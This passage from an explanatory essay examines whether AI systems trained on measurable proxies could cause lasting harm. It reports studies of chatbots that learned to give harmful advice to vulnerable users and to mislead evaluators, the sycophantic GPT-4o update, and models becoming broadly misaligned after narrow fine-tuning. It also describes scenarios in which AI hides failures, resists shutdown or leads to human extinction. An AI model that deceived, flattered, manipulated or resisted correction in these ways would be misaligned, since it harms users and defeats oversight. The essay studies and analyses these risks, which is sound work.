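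Most real people would presumably not reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy conversations with only 2 percent of users rewarding harmful advice. The chatbot learned to give harmful advice to those users and appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. The descriptions of the 2 percent hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the chatbot still targeted them when the researchers left out that hint.

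Such targeting is hard to find by sampling. Someone who reads 100 random conversations has a 13 percent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal it either, because the chatbot that targeted 2 percent of its users scored the same as it had before training.

To reduce the harmful behaviour, the researchers first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75 percent of the total. This barely reduced the behaviour but improved the chatbot's results on safety tests, which made the problem harder to notice. They then had another model remove harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them. That often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and instead talked more users out of booking.

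The models learned this behaviour without rewards far in the future, since the training covered only one or two exchanges. The main weakness of the evidence is that the users were simulated. The same behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but it is unclear whether the much larger models in use today would show it too.

### Convincing answers and correct answers

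Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real people as judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that Christiano helped to develop for simulated robots. They trained models on an automatic score that imitates the judgement of a person with limited time, then measured whether the models' answers were correct and whether people with limited time approved of them.

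In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to judge the answer. In the other task, the model wrote a program, which evaluators had ten minutes to test. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote only about two simple tests per program, so programs were scored automatically on whether they passed the two easiest official tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

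| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Passages, scored by a general model of human preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, scored by a model built for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly changed how often the models were correct. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers, sometimes supported by invented statistics. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

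When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often. This works only where someone can check correctness easily enough to use it in training. They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier version had identified flawed programs almost perfectly when researchers had deliberately trained a model to write them, but the detector did little better than guessing on the models trained on approval.

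In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the study's code and cast doubt on its result on passages. Carroll had co-led the experiments on user ratings, so the criticism did not come from sceptics about the general danger. They found that the code cut off each passage so early that the model usually received about a tenth of it. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The automatic judge was not given the passage at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

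When Chandna and colleagues switched to a newer model and gave both it and the judge the full passage, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people. They also found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task, but they didn't establish how much this mattered.

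Wen and colleagues said they had limited the information deliberately, since real supervisors can't check everything either. But their paper had presented the training as standard practice, and a company would normally give a model the document it has to answer questions about. The result is therefore weak evidence about approval training in general, but better evidence about what happens when the score can't reflect the truth, as with a police scheduling tool whose score leaves out every unreported theft.

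### The flattering update to GPT-4o

The clearest case from actual use is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also found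 that the chatbot's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it in general.

Before its release, the new model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of them specifically measured flattery. Users in a small A/B test liked it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and, starting on Monday, restored the old version over about 24 hours.

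The ratings used in training failed here because they favoured agreeable answers. User reactions in the A/B test, which helped decide whether to release the model, failed for the same reason. Ngo had hoped a separate, slower check would prevent this failure. The testers whose judgement didn't depend on ratings came closest to catching it.

OpenAI is the only source for this explanation, and its account doesn't give figures for the increase in flattery or isolate the effect of the thumbs-up signal. The company promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It solved the immediate problem within a week by restoring the old version, but it could do so because it still had that version and because users could recognise flattery this crude.

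Meta has gone further in training models on what users do. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase engagement. Seven of the eight versions released to the public between August 2024 and April 2025 did so in week-long A/B tests. The largest increases were 8.8 percent in how widely people used the chatbot and 19.4 percent in how much its users engaged with it.

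The exception was version 12. Its replies won 70.7 percent of comparisons with the previous version according to an automatic judge trained on user conversations, but engagement among its users fell by 2.9 percent. Meta concluded that it had trained the model to produce replies that the judge could not rate reliably. It then capped this win rate at 65 percent, and the next three versions increased engagement again. Meta relied mainly on trained annotators because it found users' behaviour a noisy signal. It used predicted thumbs-ups only to help select training examples.

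Stopping early succeeded in protecting engagement, but a model that held people's attention by flattering them would pass the same check. Over the whole project, measured positive tone in the chatbot's replies rose from about 45 to 60 percent, which could reflect either warmth or flattery.

### Competing for simulated customers and voters

A company that refuses to train on approval may lose customers to one that does. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied how such competition affects two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou then trained each model on the version most of the audience preferred.

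The table shows results for a variant of this training in which the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55 percent of contests against its untrained version. GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims.

| Contest | Model | Gain (points) | Messages with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
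| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Other harmful content increased too. Populist rhetoric rose from 26.7 to 29.9 percent of Qwen's campaign statements and from 23.0 to 25.0 percent of Llama's. The share of social media posts that encouraged harmful behaviour rose from 1.6 to 1.9 percent for Qwen and from 1.0 to 1.4 percent for Llama.

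The abstract makes the link between competitive gains and dishonesty look stronger than it was. It pairs a 4.9 percent gain in votes with 22.3 percent more disinformation, but the gain was Llama's and the increase was Qwen's. Its largest figure, 188.6 percent more disinformation on social media, describes Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts. Llama's increase in false sales claims is barely distinguishable from noise, because three measurements of the untrained model ranged from 1.8 to 2.5 percent. Llama also gained engagement on social media while making fewer false claims, so gaining engagement doesn't require making more of them.

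The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education, income and where they lived, without biographies. Misleading sales claims and populism again rose, by 18 and 19 percent on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

El and Zou tested one result on people. In 925 comparisons, participants preferred the trained Llama's product description 56.2 percent of the time, almost exactly what the simulation predicted. This confirms that the sales gain carries over to real readers, but not that readers would reward false claims they could check. El and Zou suggest that real users might punish fabrication.

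The increases occurred even though the models were instructed to remain truthful. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election messages, the company's system rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

If two candidates both adopted the trained model, their gains would cancel out, as with the rival campaigns for Bob's vote, but voters would receive more false claims from both.

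A later study, *Evolving Deception* (2026), examined competition in 50 simulated bidding scenarios, where, according to its title, deception wins. Its agents revise their own strategies between rounds, which makes them more like systems that plan, so the study is related to the earlier work but does not repeat it.

### Political persuasion with real participants

Much larger experiments with people also found a conflict between winning and accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which was told to argue for a given position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue before and after. The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

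The most effective training method resembles an engagement ranker. The researchers trained a program to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised a small Llama model's effect on opinion from about 6 to 9 points on a 100-point scale, roughly matching a much larger version of GPT-4o. Models from leading companies gained only about 0.6 points on average.

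Models told to supply facts and evidence also moved opinions more, by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. When told to supply facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Each extra claim was associated with a further shift in opinion of about 0.3 points.

Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. One likely reason is that a model asked for many supporting facts runs out of good ones. Nobody had asked for false claims, so the loss of accuracy supports the third premise better than the simulated elections do. But people chose the position and told the models to persuade, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether persuasion would arise without anyone wanting it.

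Giving the models personal information about participants increased persuasion by only about 0.4 points on average. This is compatible with the finding that chatbots target vulnerable users. If personal information increased persuasion by 20 points for 2 percent of people and had no effect on the rest, the average gain would also be 0.4 points.

Some of the persuasion lasted. In a follow-up one month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the original effect remained.

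The experiments studied what makes AI persuasive and did not look for ways to keep it accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that most attempts to prevent manipulative output have had mixed success. Rewarding true statements requires developers to decide what counts as true, and can accidentally reward deception that is harder to detect. Labels on AI-generated content have not proved effective, and people who know a lot about AI are just as likely to be deceived as anyone else.

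Newer work suggests that language models are still persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is now more persuasive in writing than skilled people are. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) extends tests first published with Google's Gemini 3 Pro to public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, Britain and India. It measures what people do as well as what they believe. It is unclear whether current models still lose accuracy as they become more persuasive, since a model with more knowledge has more true facts to draw on.

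### One narrow bad task, broad bad behaviour

All these studies looked for harm in the task that the training rewarded. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that harm can spread far beyond that task. They fine-tuned language models (trained them further on a specialised set of examples) to write computer code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to open-ended questions unrelated to code, on subjects such as power and society. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*. It differs from a jailbreak, in which a user gets round a model's safety training, because the affected models could still refuse directly harmful requests.

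Later researchers reproduced the effect with other kinds of bad examples. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews experiments in which Qwen, Llama and Gemma models became broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. A very small change to a model's weights was enough to cause the misalignment.

This seems to happen partly because narrow training changes something the model uses for many subjects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal activity before and after such training, and found fairly similar shifts on the training examples and the unrelated test questions. The models' activity before the training also helped predict which questions they would later answer badly, so the weak points partly existed already.

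Researchers have found it hard to prevent the effect without losing what the training was for. One method penalises a model for moving too far from its original answers. El and Zou cite an experiment in which this reduced misalignment but also made the model perform worse. Zhang and colleagues tried different training schedules to find one that taught the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere, but found no strong example. Other work in 2026 uses a related penalty to search for changes that affect only the intended task.

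Training on approval may spread harm in a similar way. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, bad behaviour learned on one subject consistently carried over to related subjects, and often to quite different kinds of conversation. El and Zou use the term "emergent misalignment" in their subtitle, but their figures cover only messages in the same contests the models trained on, so they don't show this kind of spread.

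A system that only sets prices has no opinions about society that training could make harmful. Emergent misalignment is a danger only when companies use general models for narrow jobs. As more companies do this, a model tuned to sell cases for watches could become less trustworthy on subjects its owner never thought to test.

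## Whether the harm needs systems that plan

Neither the pricing programs that learned to overcharge nor the self-copying programs that slowed down during tests could anticipate people's reactions, so at least some of the harm doesn't require planning. But the late stages of Christiano's scenario go far beyond overcharging, with a police force hiding its failures from people trying to uncover them and companies capturing their regulators.

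### Ngo's dilemma

Ngo doubted that a narrow system could do such things. He asked how anyone would train one on whether a certain kind of extortion leads to an arrest a few months later. The grocer's price setter gets a result every morning, but a program that waited six months for each result would get through only two rounds of trial and error a year.

Ngo also asked how law-enforcement software would stop surveys and studies from revealing its failures. If city officials suspect that the crime count is wrong, they can poll residents, interview victims or compare police figures with hospital records. To hide its failures from all these checks, the software would have to anticipate what people will try next and allow for many things that nobody measures. He thought this would take reasoning about as powerful and general as a human's.

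Such a system would no longer be narrow, and Ngo argued that people could also teach it better goals. Humans can follow vague instructions and learn new tasks from a few examples, and the more general a system is, the easier it should be to train in the same way. Software that could outwit a team of statisticians could presumably understand "make the streets safer". If it understood the instruction but deceived people to pursue something else, it would be a familiar kind of misaligned agent, and the danger would have little to do with easily measured goals.

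The first half of this dilemma is convincing when people resist. But German drivers did not investigate petrol margins that were 3 cents too high, so the software did not have to outwit them. The second half is weaker, because owners do not have to train a system on the best goal it could learn. A general model like GPT-4o can explain flattery, yet OpenAI trained it partly on thumbs-up ratings that favoured flattery.

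### Steering and drifting

Christiano partly agreed. He had compared Facebook's feed to a toaster and thought A/B testing came closer to steering, but he accepted that even such tests could steer the distant future only if what a system learned in them carried over to much longer periods. This is because slow tests allow few rounds of selection. In ten years, a company can make about 520 successive selections if each test takes a week, ten if each takes a year, and one if each takes ten years. Testing more versions at once gives the company more options in each round but doesn't increase the number of rounds.

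Selection without planning therefore works mainly on short-term effects. Thousands of such systems could still lead society to a bad outcome, because small effects in the same direction add up, but nothing would be aiming for that outcome. This makes the damage easier to repair. For example, if city hall paid for another clerk at the police front desk, the scheduling tool would not try to get the clerk dismissed.

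Clarke gave the example of an AI police service that has limited resources and must minimise complaints before the end of the day. It might offer better protection to people who don't file complaints, but it won't run advertisements to convince the public that complaining is pointless, because they would take too long to work. A more general system could do much more to prevent reform, such as cutting funds for research on AI with better goals or undermining the reformers' leaders.

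The daily limit protects less if somebody selects among such systems over a longer period. Suppose that every January the city renews its contract only with the supplier whose software drew the fewest complaints in the past year. Software whose small favours discourage complaints for months will then be chosen over software whose favours wear off overnight, even though each program optimises only for the current day. Krueger and colleagues saw a similar effect when they copied the most successful learners in a population. But the city would make only ten selections in a decade, so it would probably find only strategies simple enough to turn up by chance.

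### Long-term goals from short-term training

Christiano and Ngo disagreed about what a system that understands the world would do if people trained it on tasks with quick results and then gave it tasks with slow results.

Christiano thought a system trained on short tasks might well pursue a longer version of the same measured goal. If it predicts well over 1, 10 and 100 minutes, it may also predict well over 1,000. A month is about 2.6 million seconds, so training on tasks that last between a second and a month already covers more than six powers of ten, and extending that to two years adds little more than one. Developers would have a strong reason to try longer tasks, because useful work usually involves preparing for the future and gaining flexible influence. A plan to get rich in 100 minutes is almost useless outside areas like day trading. Christiano thought developers could realistically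 collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans to train on.

Ngo replied that a longer version of a task is often a different task. An officer could reduce reported crime over the next ten minutes by leaving the phone off the hook, but that wouldn't work over ten years. Adding to somebody's knowledge in ten minutes means telling them something, but over a year it might mean doing original research. Ngo therefore didn't expect a goal like "reduce reported crime" to carry over from short tasks to long ones. He expected systems to learn a general motivation to follow instructions, because developers can train them on a very wide range of instructions. He argued that this motivation has no strong bias towards easily measured goals.

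Christiano answered that a system might instead learn to do whatever the person giving the instruction would rate highly. This differs from following the instruction only when a bad result looks good, as when the simulated robot hand seemed to grasp an object, and in those cases training rewards seeking the high rating. Ngo accepted this, but thought following instructions was the more natural thing to learn. Systems are bad at fooling people during most of their training, and they respond to instructions they are given but may not be given the rating. Christiano thought models were already starting to respond to quirks in how people evaluated them.

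Later experiments support Christiano on that last point. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings, and the chatbots learned to treat users differently according to what each would reward. But the training covered only one or two exchanges, so it doesn't show whether a system would pursue high ratings over years. Christiano was far from certain how things would turn out. He put the chance of a good outcome, if people really tried, at either at least 25 percent or at most 75 percent, depending on whom he was arguing with.

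Neither answer gives much support to the argument about narrow systems. If Christiano is right, short-term training can produce systems that pursue long-term goals, but those systems are agents. If Ngo is right, capable systems will mostly do as people ask. The grocer's price setter is neither kind of system, because nobody can give it a task that lasts a year.

### Planning by the people who use the tools

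Ngo's dilemma depends on the assumption that any planning must happen inside the software, but people can do the planning instead. The company that profits from a feed ranker can hire a lobbyist, even though the ranker can't, and a police department's managers can discredit a survey. Stuxnet, the program that the United States used to sabotage Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no aims of its own, but people spent years planning its use.

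This is a good reply to Ngo, but it gives up part of the fourth premise, because the harm then needs a planner. It also makes some familiar remedies available, since investigators can read managers' emails and courts can punish the managers.

Software may find a harmful but profitable practice that nobody was looking for, and people may defend it once they depend on the profit. In that case, the harm starts without planning, but people have to plan to keep it going against opposition.

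### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, offered a different explanation of how harm could persist in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, posted in March 2021. A *robust agent-agnostic process* tends to continue even if someone interrupts part of it, no matter who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere.

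His main example, the *production web*, ends in human extinction:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing companies use it to build management assistants, which study a firm's finances and communications and recommend more profitable decisions.
2. Managers discover that the software can manage their staff directly. Firms that automate less begin to fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry.
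3. The most automated firms trade increasingly with one another. They include suppliers of materials, builders, utilities and factories whose robots can make almost anything. Together they can operate without anything from outside firms.
4. One firm develops engineering software that improves the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace almost all the workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
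5. Banks are too slow for these firms, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they would need for an audit. Goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to convince a court that the firms are harming consumers.
6. People eventually agree that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then they depend on the firms and can't stop them. The firms gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

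In Critch's second version, firms automate engineering before management. In a third, banks automate to keep up with the firms, and countries with strict rules either relax them or lose importance. The ending stays the same because competition still rewards faster production. Critch therefore thinks making each AI system safe may not be enough, and that people also need to reduce the competitive pressure.

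The story shows how a disaster could happen without anyone intending it, but it includes a lot of planning. The first step is a planning algorithm, and the automated firms later negotiate deals and defend their factories. If programs that set prices and rank feeds replaced the management assistants, the story would stop at the second step, because those programs can't run a company.

One commenter asked why firms would let the oxygen run out if their software served their shareholders. The commenter argued that an automated chief executive serving shareholders would presumably explain the danger to the board and ask for help. Critch replied that boards would have told the software to stop consulting them, because the meetings made their firms uncompetitive. Each board would want the others to slow down, but they would fail to reach an agreement.

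He also argued that software will never serve its owners perfectly, and that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is nowhere near 1 (it is almost zero). But this calculation applies only if small faults compound and nobody corrects them. After 10,000 decisions the same calculation gives 0.37, and the owners might well have noticed a problem by then.

The competitive pressure does apply to narrow systems. If a grocer gives up its pricing software and loses money, a rival that uses the same software can take over its customers and premises. The software can therefore stay in use without anyone planning it.

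### Persuasion as an exception

Ngo thought his first objection might not apply to a few tasks, including persuasion. Many people can give detailed feedback on attempts to persuade them. Persuading one person depends little on events elsewhere, and human psychology changes slowly, so old data remain useful. These three features also help to show what narrow systems might manage in other areas:

| Task | Plenty of feedback | Depends little on events elsewhere | Old data remain useful |
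|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading one person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Setting petrol prices | Yes | Partly, since rivals react | Mostly |
| Hiding false crime records from an inquiry | No | No | No |

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo considered where better persuasion might lead and described six kinds of tool. Analysers test and target messages, feeds select what people see, chatbots talk to people, and coaches advise users on how to persuade others. The other two are drugs that make people more suggestible and inputs designed to make an AI system change its allegiance. Most of these already existed in some form, and he saw no reason they couldn't improve a great deal before AI reached human-level general intelligence.

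Kokotajlo called his essay speculation. He expected a gradual rather than sudden decline in how well societies reason together, which would make other problems harder to notice and solve. He thought even a tool that made a message spread 10 percent better would matter. If that advantage applied every time people passed the message on, the message would be 2.6 times as common as an otherwise equal rival after 10 rounds and 117 times as common after 50, though rivals would probably get similar tools long before then. He gave a 5 percent chance that persuasion tools were a more important problem than AI alignment.

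Kokotajlo expected the tools to leave the world with fewer but more powerful ideologies, because large movements have more money and data. A commenter suggested that the number might stay the same while each became harder to leave, and Kokotajlo thought this might be right. He later regretted a subtitle that described the scenario as an AI takeover without general intelligence or agency.

Ngo distinguished between propaganda aimed at the public and "mind-hacking", meaning powerful persuasion aimed at particular people, such as politicians. He thought governments would act quickly against mind-hacking, since powerful people would be the main targets and software could learn to detect the unusual behaviour it involves. He expected propaganda to affect each person less but to be harder to stop, and thought its main danger was that it could help totalitarian movements take power. He thought AI-driven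 addiction could become a large public health problem but not a catastrophe, because people would learn to avoid it, as most avoid heroin.

Hackenburg and colleagues later succeeded in picking the most persuasive reply at each turn, which supports the view that software can persuade better without a long-term plan of its own. But people had chosen the political position, just as people would choose the message in the propaganda Ngo describes and the ideological struggles Kokotajlo describes. Such tools could do great harm without satisfying the fourth premise, because somebody is using them to carry out a plan.

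A feed optimized only for engagement is closer to the premise, since nobody has to choose which beliefs it spreads. But the effects researchers have measured on real feeds are much smaller than those Kokotajlo feared from deliberate persuasion.

### Would a world of narrow tools last?

If companies replace narrow systems with agents, the narrow systems may not be in use long enough to produce a long-run catastrophe. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described a future in which companies would not need to replace them. AI would reach and surpass human abilities as a large collection of services, each performing particular tasks. Some of these services would develop new ones. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and progress would not depend on them.

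Drexler argued that even very capable advisers need not learn to manipulate their clients. Suppose a plan is worth 10 points if the client adopts it. Clients adopt it half the time if the adviser describes it plainly and 90 percent of the time if the adviser flatters them. An adviser scored on actual results averages 5 points without flattery and 9 with it, so training favours flattery. An adviser scored on how well the plan would work if adopted gets 10 either way and gains nothing by flattering. But Drexler acknowledged that competition might favour systems with "perversely appealing messages", and he listed seductive and addictive applications among the risks. A world of safe, bounded services could therefore still suffer much of the harm in the narrow version.

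Ngo, who had discussed the proposal with Drexler several times, responded in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He thought the ideas were important but was sceptical of many of the conclusions.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that a world of tool AIs would be unstable. The essay takes its distinction between tools and agents from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. A tool calculates which action would score best and shows the result to a person, whereas an agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route and lets the driver decide.

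Gwern's first argument is economic. If human approval takes half the time of a trading decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed, so a firm that removes the human has a large advantage. Human judgement may also stop helping. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By about 2007, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake.

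The second argument is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that were missing from the human games. An agent can also match a tool on any task where acting doesn't help, if it learns not to act. One critic replied that companies will use both, because agents have their uses but large predictive models trained on fixed data do most of the intellectual work.

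The grocer's price setter is an agent by Karnofsky's definition if it changes prices without anyone's approval, even though it doesn't plan. The program that sold futures during the 2010 flash crash was also an agent in this sense. Gwern makes a strong case that companies will remove people from such decisions, but the systems that replace them needn't plan. In a comment on Clarke's essay, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that long-term planning brings large economic, political and military gains, so each organisation has a reason to build systems capable of it, even if everyone eventually suffers.

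*Tools want to become agents* argues that a planning tool might itself recommend being turned into an agent. If somebody asks it for the best plan within their resources, the tool is one of those resources, and the best plan may involve letting it act. This applies only to a tool that already makes broad plans. A feed ranker outputs an ordered list of posts, which can't include such a recommendation.

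In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed building "Scientist AI", a powerful non-agentic system that would develop theories to explain its observations and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals in the world. It could also check an agent's proposed actions so that people could block those too likely to cause harm. Such checks would be useful against a single dangerous act, but less useful against the harms in the narrow version. A price increase of a fraction of a cent would pass almost any such check, and so would each of the next thousand increases, unless somebody also asked about their combined effect.

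Four years after publishing his forecast, Drexler thought the services model fitted reality quite well, but language models had made general agents easier to build than he had expected, and he thought developers would probably build them. Developers have since done so, and as of late 2026 the leading general models work as agents on long tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to users wanting agents and companies profiting from supplying them.

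Narrow rankers and price setters remain in use alongside these agents because they are fast and cheap to run, and a company gains little by having an agent deliberate over every post in a feed. It may gain more by putting an agent in charge of the ranker. The agent could change what the ranker rewards, run tests for months and predict how users or regulators will respond. The ranker would still be narrow and non-agentic, but any harm from the agent's strategy would involve planning.

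## Whether society can correct course

A harmful proxy does little lasting damage if a company, a court or a government replaces it within a few years. The argument's fifth premise is that nobody replaces such a proxy in time.

Correcting course takes several steps, and society can fail at any of them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires, among other things, the ability to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. By this definition, people can lose control without a machine gaining it, and AI far below superintelligence can cause the loss. In the hypothetical city, the mayor can still choose a police policy and carry it out, but no longer knows how much crime there is.

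For a bad system to be locked in permanently, something also has to push the yearly chance of fixing it towards zero. If people have a 5 percent chance of fixing it each year, it has about an 8 percent chance of lasting 50 years and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting a century. Even if the chance is only 1 percent a year, somebody will probably fix it within a century.

### Five routes to lock-in

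Clarke thought the first three of the five forces behind lock-in would mostly delay repair, and the last two could make a failure permanent.

The first is a collective action problem. A grocer that switches off its pricing software loses margin to rivals that keep theirs, so each grocer waits for the others to go first, even if all would accept a common ban. A government can solve this by binding everyone at once, though it may choose a bad rule, as Germany probably did with petrol.

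The next obstacle is regulatory capture, because people who profit from a system will lobby to keep it. Clarke's example was that Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019. That shows how much the company wanted to influence the rules, but not that it succeeded, and courts and regulators have since acted against social media feeds.

Ambiguity about whether anything is wrong may be harder to overcome. Clarke pointed out that a position is easier to argue for when clear measurements support it. A police chief defending the scheduling tool can show the city council a chart of falling crime reports, while a critic may have only a feeling that the streets are no safer.

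To illustrate dependency, Clarke imagined research showing that using electricity would eventually make humanity's future worse. People would probably modify the grid and try to discredit the research, but they would not give up electricity, because doing so would destabilise society and expose it to other dangers. Societies also lose skills they no longer use. If AI did most of the work of doctors and lawyers, for example, societies would probably close most medical and law schools to save money.

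Narrow systems seem to create much less dependence. A grocer could return to weekly price changes within days, though it would lose some profit, and a social network could show posts in chronological order instead.

The last route is opposition from the systems themselves, which could take two forms. They might do their jobs so well that life satisfaction, health statistics and GDP all look excellent, and nobody realises anything is wrong. Or they might resist when people try to switch them off. Systems that don't plan could only do the first, which is an extreme case of ambiguity.

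Shah agreed with much of Clarke's analysis, but he expected lock-in to come mainly from dependency and opposition and considered the other three routes less important. If he is right, the case for the narrow version is weak, because it has to rely mostly on those three.

### Climate, farming and New Zealand

Clarke looked for these routes in three historical cases. One was climate change, where electricity companies that burned fossil fuels could outcompete those that did not, five oil companies spent €251 million lobbying the European Union from 2010, and scientists did not reach a consensus on the human contribution until the 1990s. Some of the damage became irreversible in the meantime, but Clarke acknowledged that this was because of physics. A government can order a company to change what its software maximises, but it can't restore a lost ice sheet. Climate change is good evidence that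 the first three routes cause long delays, but poor evidence that they cause lock-in.

The second case is the agricultural revolution. Farming arguably made the average life worse for thousands of years, because it brought epidemics, harder physical work and, according to a disputed reading of ancient skeletons, a poorer diet. But farming communities grew larger than their hunter-gatherer neighbours and displaced them. After some generations, the farmers had too many people to feed by hunting, and had probably lost the skills to hunt as well.

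The adoption of farming is the best of the three precedents for the argument about narrow AI systems, because crops don't plan and nobody had to intend the result. However, early farmers were not pursuing a measurable proxy instead of what they cared about, so the case supports only the claim that a society can become unable to change course. It is also unclear whether farming put humanity on a worse trajectory, since later improvements in health and comfort depended on it.

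The Māori were the only inhabitants of New Zealand in 1769, but by 1872 the British had a large say in the country's future. Each tribe had good reason to sell land for guns and metal tools, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Trade made the Māori richer at first, and about 540 chiefs signed the Māori text of the Treaty of Waitangi. But the British paid very little for the land. In 1848, they bought more than 30 percent of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once established, they broke land agreements, confiscated more land and fought wars.

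Shah thought this case fitted Christiano's scenario surprisingly well. It fits the narrow version only until the British turned to confiscation and war. Before then, each tribe's sensible decisions added up to a collective loss. But the loss became permanent because people with plans of their own defended their gains by force.

In all three cases, something did become hard to reverse, so they can't show how often the same pressures fail to have that effect. Clarke suggested looking for historical cases where they failed. Ngo mentioned one candidate in a discussion of inequality. Britain ended its slave trade at great expense, although powerful people profited from it, and Ngo gave much of the credit to moral concern among the existing elite.

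Clarke expected the pressures to be stronger with AI than in the precedents. Misinformation could prevent collective action by splitting people's attention, even if it convinced no one. AI would also be doing most of the economy's work, which no earlier technology has done. The effect of speed was harder to judge. People are more likely to notice harm that comes quickly, but they have less time to respond. If it comes slowly, they may ignore the warnings. The contrast between the flash crash and the German petrol margins partly supports this.

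### How bad the result could be

Christiano's essay left the severity of the outcome unclear, and Clarke listed four possibilities:

1. People become vastly less powerful than AI systems and slowly go extinct, much as insect species do today.
2. AI cures disease and ageing, but people have no real freedom or understanding of the world and spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual realities.
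3. Life is better than today, but human values are only one influence among many, and people can use only about 1 percent of the resources in the reachable universe.
4. Life is much better than today because people kept correcting the proxies, though humanity still misses out on some of what it could have had.

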